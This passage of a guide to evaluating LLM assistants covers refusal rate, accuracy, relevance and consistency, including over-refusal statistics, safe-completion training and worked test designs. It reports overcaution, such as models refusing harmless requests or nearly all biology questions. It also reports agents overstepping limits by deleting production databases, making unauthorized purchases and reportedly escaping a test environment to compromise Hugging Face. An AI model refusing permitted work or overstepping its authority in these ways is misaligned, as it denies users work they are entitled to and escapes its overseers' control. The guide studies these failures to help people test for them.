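|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

All four models look safe, and Llama looks safest, if we consider only the altered harmful requests. But Llama refused the harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Under attack, Mistral mostly became more reluctant to answer anything, which made it appear much safer.

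The usual metric can also hide progress. Zhang and colleagues used the same method to test versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had released from several stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of altered harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. J rose from 0.20 to 0.46 because the model answered more of the harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tester who sends only harmful requests can't tell whether a model recognizes harm or just rejects the altered format. They take no position on whether models should refuse all such text, which could be sensible because few legitimate users write that way. The results come from small models, and the effect varies with the alteration. Llama's J was zero under the first alteration and 0.18 under a second.

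### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Its earlier models learned to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. The two pyrotechnics prompts show the weakness of this approach, since o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the suspicious one. Yuan and colleagues propose judging the response instead. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety policy allows. For example, if someone asks for the most effective strategies car thieves use, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical instructions. It still refuses when it can't safely give even partial help, preferably explaining why and offering an alternative.

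During training, one model scores the safety of each response from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations of the policy. Another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1, and gives credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals. The reward is the product:

reward = safety × helpfulness

These invented scores for the question about car thieves show the effect:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
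|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Overview of well-known methods, with advice for car owners | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

Because the scores multiply, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero.

To evaluate the finished models, OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and generated four responses to each. A model judge labelled each response safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and clear answer). It also rated possible harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how severe and how likely it was.

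GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. The models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the other on benign and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its helpfulness score on malicious prompts was more than a point higher, partly because the scale always gives a bare refusal a 1.

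GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses had moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking produced fewer unsafe responses than o3, so its lower percentage means it produced fewer of these more severe responses too.

OpenAI trained the models, wrote the policy and ran the tests, and it had recently relaxed the policy on illegal activity. The ratings from outside reviewers, who didn't see the policy, are therefore especially useful. Three to five reviewers compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts. For the smaller model, they rated 90% of the safe-completion version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time.

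A model trained this way may refuse less without being any less safe, and a ranking by refusal rate would penalize it. This makes the RefusalBench results harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17.0% of dual-use prompts, but it gave only partial help on another 64.3%. Partial help could mean a safe overview or a dangerous procedure with a disclaimer, and Weidener and colleagues haven't yet examined which it was.

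### Refusals in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, uses a safe completion rate, which is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. The prompts come from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The card also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

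In OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI explains in the system card that it designed the attacks in a similar set to defeat earlier models, so lower refusal rates are expected for those models.

Anthropic reports harmful and benign requests separately. *Section 8*, an outside summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results:

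| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.84% | 99.27% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.06% | 0.71% |

Mythos Preview did better on benign requests and worse on harmful ones. Almost all of the decline on harmful requests came from those about illegal and controlled substances, where it failed more than a quarter of the time. This weakness isn't visible in the overall rate of nearly 98%.

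More recent system cards report different combinations of harmlessness and over-refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. Its card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model, so making a model more harmless doesn't always require accepting more over-refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that over-refusal was rare, but undesirable responses to single harmful requests were somewhat more common than in recent Claude models.

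Anthropic ran those September tests on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly. The public version, Fable 5.1, is the same model with stricter filters that still block some benign cybersecurity requests, so the results don't fully describe what the public gets.

Such filters had a very large effect in Fable 5, the previous version. Anthropic's card reported very low over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, but in tests by Vals AI, a testing company, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In Artificial Analysis's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over on about 8% of tasks. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. These figures are compatible because most users rarely ask about biology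 or cybersecurity. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### Refusal as a minimum check

The refusal rate works best as a minimum check on requests that are unambiguously harmful. If experts agree that a prompt is dangerous and has no legitimate purpose, refusing it turns away no legitimate user. A model that regularly helps with such requests has a serious problem, however well it performs on other measures.

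RefusalBench includes 15 openly harmful prompts, which Weidener and colleagues expected a well-aligned model to refuse in at least 95% of trials. Eight of the 19 models met that threshold. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 trials, so their low refusal rates on the main benchmark can't be attributed to good judgment about which research is legitimate.

A tester should still read the responses that fail. The researchers applied a keyword rule to the first 600 characters, so a harmless change of subject would count as a failure. Safe completions are now common, so it makes more sense to pass any response that gives no harmful help.

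The check can't rank the models that pass it. Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 each refused in all 75 trials, but Kimi and Opus 4.7 also refused most of the benign research prompts, while Grok refused 3%. Passing also doesn't show that a model can resist attacks, because RefusalBench doesn't include any.

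## Choosing and reporting the four metrics together

An assistant that replies "I can't help with that" to every request is useless, but it gets perfect scores for refusal, consistency and hallucination rate. Its relevance rating should be low, because the replies contain nothing that users asked for. But if testers leave all refusals out of the relevance score, they will have no ratings to average. It is better to leave out only refusals of harmful prompts and rate refusals of legitimate ones 1.

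The OECD catalogue's entry on refusal rate recommends pairing it with accuracy on accepted requests and with rates of harm. Those metrics wouldn't expose this assistant either, because it accepts no requests, so its accuracy on them is undefined and its rate of harm is zero. The entry also mentions desired coverage, the share of requests a system should handle, which does expose it.

A real test can have the same gap. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, warns that an app may look safe because it refuses most requests. It also describes a public health chatbot test that used a five-point safety scale and gave full refusals the safest score, so the always-declining assistant would have had a perfect score.

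### Which pairs of metrics expose which failure

Suppose a tester gives three systems 100 legitimate factual questions and 100 harmful requests. The first system declines everything. The second answers everything and guesses when it doesn't know. The third, the balanced system, abstains when it is unsure and refuses most harmful requests. Answers average 4.8 for relevance, while refusals and abstentions get a 1.

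| | Declines all | Always answers | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0% | 60% | 55% |
| Wrong answers | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Mean relevance | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Same answer when repeated | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| Legitimate questions refused | 100% | 0% | 2% |

Always answering or always declining is enough to get the best score on each row, so the balanced system comes first only when the tester combines rows. Its net score is 47, compared with 20 for the system that always answers and 0 for the one that always declines. Its Youden's J is 0.90, compared with 0 for both of the others.

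These pairs are the most useful:

| Pair | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful and of legitimate requests | Refusing or answering regardless of harm |
| Correct and wrong answers | Guessing, or abstaining too much |
| Consistency and correct answers | Repeating a wrong or useless reply |
| Relevance and wrong answers | Addressing the question with false information |

No single pair of metrics is enough. Measuring correct answers and refusals of harmful requests does distinguish the three systems above. But if the second system refused 92% of harmful requests and still guessed at everything else, it would do at least as well as the balanced system on both measures, despite its 40 wrong answers.

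### How improving one number changes the others

A safety filter illustrates the trade-off between the two kinds of refusal. Suppose a filter gives each request a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it might block 70% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise these figures to 90% and 12%. IMDA warns of this effect and suggests adding a second filter for harmful content that the first can't recognize. A filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones can improve both rates.

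Reducing hallucinations often means losing some correct answers, as happened when Kalai and colleagues had each model abstain if its two answers disagreed. Abstaining may also lower the relevance score, since "I don't know" doesn't give the user what they asked for. Ranking systems by average relevance would then encourage guessing, as ranking them by accuracy does.

Longer answers may get higher relevance ratings from a judge that favours length. The evidence for this is indirect, because Soumik's test of padded responses measured overall preference rather than relevance. Extra text also gives a system more chances to make a false claim.

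Lowering the temperature, which IMDA suggests for inconsistent results, can make answers match more often without making them more accurate. Better accuracy does not reliably improve consistency either. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly.

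Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes further, concluding from recent studies that training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, consistently made others, such as accuracy, worse. But OpenAI's safe-completion training made a model's answers safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful overall, so these trade-offs depend on the training method. A tester therefore has to measure all four metrics again after each change to find out whether any got worse.

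### One index or several minimums

A single index makes systems easy to rank, but it lets a good score on one metric make up for a terrible score on another. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a real example. Raschka (2026) lists the weights in version 5.0, which covers nine evaluations:

| Category | Weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 15%, 5% and 5% for three tests of professional tasks |
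| Coding | 15% and 10% for two tests |
| Science | 15% and 10% for two tests |
| General | 10% for factual accuracy, 5% for one minus the hallucination rate, 10% for difficult exam questions |

The assistant that always declines would get all 5 points for hallucination rate and presumably no others. Those 5 points are not trivial, since Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 in total. The index also doesn't measure relevance, run-to-run consistency or refusals of harmful requests. These omissions are reasonable for a capability index, and Raschka uses the index only as a broad check on new models, but a high total doesn't mean that a model is safe.

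An index of all four metrics would have the same weakness. Suppose a tester converts relevance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, with 1 becoming 0 and 5 becoming 100, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. The tester then averages the result with the share of harmful requests refused, the share of factual questions without a wrong answer, and consistency.

| Weights | Declines all | Always answers | Balanced |
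|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 75 | 61 | 82 |
| Relevance 10%, the others 30% each | 90 | 55 | 87 |

The useless system comes second with equal weights, and first if relevance gets less than about 15% of the weight and the other three metrics share the rest equally. No published formula settles the right weights. Stanford HAI reports that there is no framework for such trade-offs, and NIST, the US standards agency, was still planning to explore weights after it piloted an evaluation that combines different kinds of evidence.

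The alternative is to set a threshold for each metric that matters and rank only the systems that meet them all. If a system must refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 5% of legitimate ones, only the balanced system remains. A good score on one metric then can't make up for a dangerous failure on another, though the tester still has to decide how much each failure matters.

IMDA distinguishes two kinds of threshold. A hard gate is for severe or irreversible harm, such as content that supports terrorism, and the test should produce no failures. A comparative threshold requires a system to do at least as well as a baseline, such as its previous version or the people who now do the work. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an average with hard gates. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe responses across all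 1,600 prompts. But a single harmful failure in a high-stakes category still needs investigation.

A system can also pass a threshold when its true rate is below it. If a system gives 192 safe responses to 200 prompts, it scores 96% and passes a 95% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 94% would pass this test about a third of the time. For serious risks, it is safer to require the whole confidence interval to be above the threshold, and to use enough prompts to make that possible.

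### A procedure for choosing

The best place to start is the decision that the test is meant to inform, since some metrics may have no bearing on it.

1. **Name the decision.** "Should we release this version to the public?" needs different evidence from "Which of these two models writes better summaries?" It also matters whether a person will check the output. Princeton University's researchers point out that 90% accuracy may be good enough for a system that assists someone but too low for one that acts alone.
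2. **List the costly errors.** Include errors of omission, such as a missing warning or an unnecessary refusal.
3. **Pick a metric and a denominator for each error.** For dangerous errors, count the responses that contain one instead of averaging over all claims.
4. **Check the grader.** Compare it with people on the kinds of response that matter most, separately for each system.
5. **Set the number of prompts and runs.** Base them on the smallest failure rate or difference that would change the decision.
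6. **Fix the thresholds before testing.** IMDA recommends this to stop people from moving the goalposts once they have seen the results. It allows changes afterwards, but they need a justification, such as a new safeguard that catches the error later.

The fifth step often leads to larger tests than people expect. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are enough to find common problems. But the 95% interval for a system's failure rate still extends to 7.1% if it passes all 50 prompts, and to 1.8% if it passes all 200.

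Detecting rare failures takes far more prompts. If a model fails on 0.01% of prompts, an evaluation needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA seriously underestimates this number at roughly 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance.

The tester also needs to hold back prompts for the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of a test set to adjust the prompts and settings and reporting results on the other 20–30%. It calls this a rule of thumb, and the number of prompts matters more than the split. A 200-prompt set would leave only 40 to 60 for the final test, which is too few to check most thresholds.

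### Worked use: a medicines information service

Suppose a health service wants to offer the public an assistant that answers questions such as "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" The service must decide whether to release it without a pharmacist checking each reply. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot with 17 organizations that use generative AI, tolerance for error is lower in a clinical application than in a customer-service chatbot.

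The worst error is a reply that could injure someone, through a false statement or a missing warning. Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, so a reply that discusses only stomach upset could be dangerous even if every claim in it is true. Pharmacists therefore write the essential facts for each question in advance. The metric is the share of all legitimate questions that get a dangerous reply, and the hard gate requires this share to be zero in the test.

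An abstention such as "Please ask a pharmacist" costs the user some time. If the service decides that a wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, it can rank the remaining candidates with a penalty of 9. These are invented results for two candidates on 400 questions:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 360 | 380 |
| Wrong but harmless | 12 | 12 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 4 |
| Abstained | 28 | 4 |
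| Accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Net score | 87 | 91 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 63 | 59 |

Q has the higher accuracy and net score, but it fails the gate. If its developers fix the four dangerous answers, they need new questions for the next test, because repeating the same four questions would show only that those answers are fixed.

P passes, but its dangerous-reply rate could still be as high as 0.9%. If the service answers 10,000 questions a month, that would be about 90 dangerous replies. This upper limit rises to 1.1% if a model judge did the grading and misses a fifth of dangerous replies. Lowering it to 0.1% would take thousands more test questions, so the health service may decide to keep a pharmacist involved while it collects more evidence.

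The other metrics are secondary. To check consistency, the tester runs the 50 riskiest questions ten times each and requires a safe reply every time. The over-refusal rate should be calculated over legitimate questions that sound alarming, such as "I took two extra paracetamol by mistake. What should I do?" A refusal could delay treatment, so the tester counts it as a dangerous reply. At least 90% of answers should score 4 or 5 for relevance, because padding can hide a warning.

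### Worked use: a fiction-writing tool

Now suppose a company is deciding whether to replace a tool that helps novelists draft scenes with a new version. "The Moon fell into the sea in 1842" may be a good opening line for a novel, so checking claims against the real world would mostly penalize invention. IMDA likewise expects hallucination in a poetry app to do little harm. A useful factuality test would check scenes against the writer's own draft, such as whether a character who lost an arm in chapter two has both arms in chapter nine.

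The most common serious error is probably a scene that ignores the writer's brief, so relevance is the main metric. Several writers rate how much of the brief each scene follows, then choose between the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

Consistency should be measured separately for content and for refusals. Five requests for a plot twist should produce different twists, so a high share of matching answers is a fault. But the decision to refuse should be consistent, so the tool shouldn't write a murder scene one day and refuse the same request the next.

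To measure over-refusal, the tester uses only legitimate requests for violent, criminal or otherwise dark scenes. If these were a tenth of all requests, a tool that refused 10% of them and nothing else would have an overall refusal rate of only 1%, but crime writers would still find it maddening. A scene that leaves out the violence the writer asked for should count as a partial refusal.

The hard gate is for content that would be harmful even in a story. A novel can show a poisoner planning a murder without giving the reader a working recipe. The tester should check whether the response contains usable instructions, because a harmless murder scene and a real recipe both count as non-refusals in the refusal rate.

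The two uses lead to different tests:

| | Medicines service | Fiction tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Zero dangerous replies, then rank with a penalty of 9 | Grounding in the writer's draft |
| Relevance | At least 90% of answers rated 4 or 5 | Main basis for ranking |
| Consistency | Safe in all ten runs of risky questions | Varied plots, consistent refusals |
| Over-refusal | Zero on urgent questions | No higher than the old version on dark scenes |
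| Harmful content | Zero unsafe responses in the test | Zero usable instructions for serious harm |

The fiction tool's most likely errors are frequent and fairly mild, so 100 to 200 briefs would be a sensible start. Only the last row needs a much larger test.

### What to report for each metric

Official guidance on reporting is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on automated tests of language models, which NIST published in January 2026. According to a comment from Princeton University researchers, the draft's last part, on analysis and reporting, asks evaluators to measure uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The researchers want it to also ask for the variation between runs on each task, worst-case results and the severity of failures.

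The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a more detailed list of what to record, including the model version, provider, prompts, settings, code version, and full logs for both the model and any model judge. It also says testers should state whether safeguards were on and whether the model wrote anything suggesting that it knew it was being tested. The guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, so the last row below is based on the problems described in earlier sections.

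| Metric | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| All four | System version, date, settings and filters; source and number of prompts; runs per prompt; confidence interval; grader and its agreement with people |
| Factual accuracy | Counts of correct, wrong and abstained answers; whether search was on; source of the reference answers or evidence |
| Relevance | Wording of the item and labels; share of responses at each rating; number of raters and their agreement; treatment of refusals and abstentions |
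| Consistency | Whether the test compares text, answers or scores; results for each question; accuracy on the same questions |
| Refusal rate | Definition of refusal; treatment of partial answers and blocked responses; unsafe-response rate; over-refusal rate; attempts per prompt |

The report should also state whether the confidence interval applies only to the questions in the test or to all similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, about a publication on statistical models for AI tests, calls accuracy on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar questions "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

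An average can also hide the difference between steady and unpredictable systems. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical arguments, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for the tables.

"The medicines assistant is 90% accurate" leaves out nearly everything in the table above. A better version for candidate P would be "On 400 questions sampled from users' messages, each asked once with search on, it answered 90% correctly (95% interval 87–93%), gave wrong answers to 3% and abstained on 7%. Pharmacists found no dangerous replies, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%." This is short enough for a summary, and the rest can go in an appendix.

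Testers can also write most of the report before they see any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, which includes having the experiments and a draft report reviewed and approved before testing starts. This makes it harder for testers to switch from accuracy to net score after seeing that a favoured model does better on net score.

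### Harm that none of the four metrics registers

All four metrics score what a system writes, so they can miss harm caused by its actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes their only copies of the family photos and replies, "I've freed 40 gigabytes." The reply is true and relevant, and there was no harmful request to refuse. If the agent did the same in every run, all four metrics would look fine.

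Real agents have made mistakes of this kind. Princeton University researchers mention agents deleting production databases and making unauthorized purchases. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test that scored only the models' final answers could have missed this behavior.

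Some harmful text also gets good scores. If a customer-service assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger, the answer may be true, relevant and consistent. A refusal test would catch this only if it included requests for private data. IMDA treats data leakage and biased decisions as separate risks with their own tests. It also warns that harmful content can emerge gradually over a conversation, so a single-prompt test may miss it.

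For agents, the tester needs a record of every action and a list of things the agent must not do, such as spending money without permission. The Princeton researchers used a language model to check complete records against such rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate its severity. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores didn't reveal.
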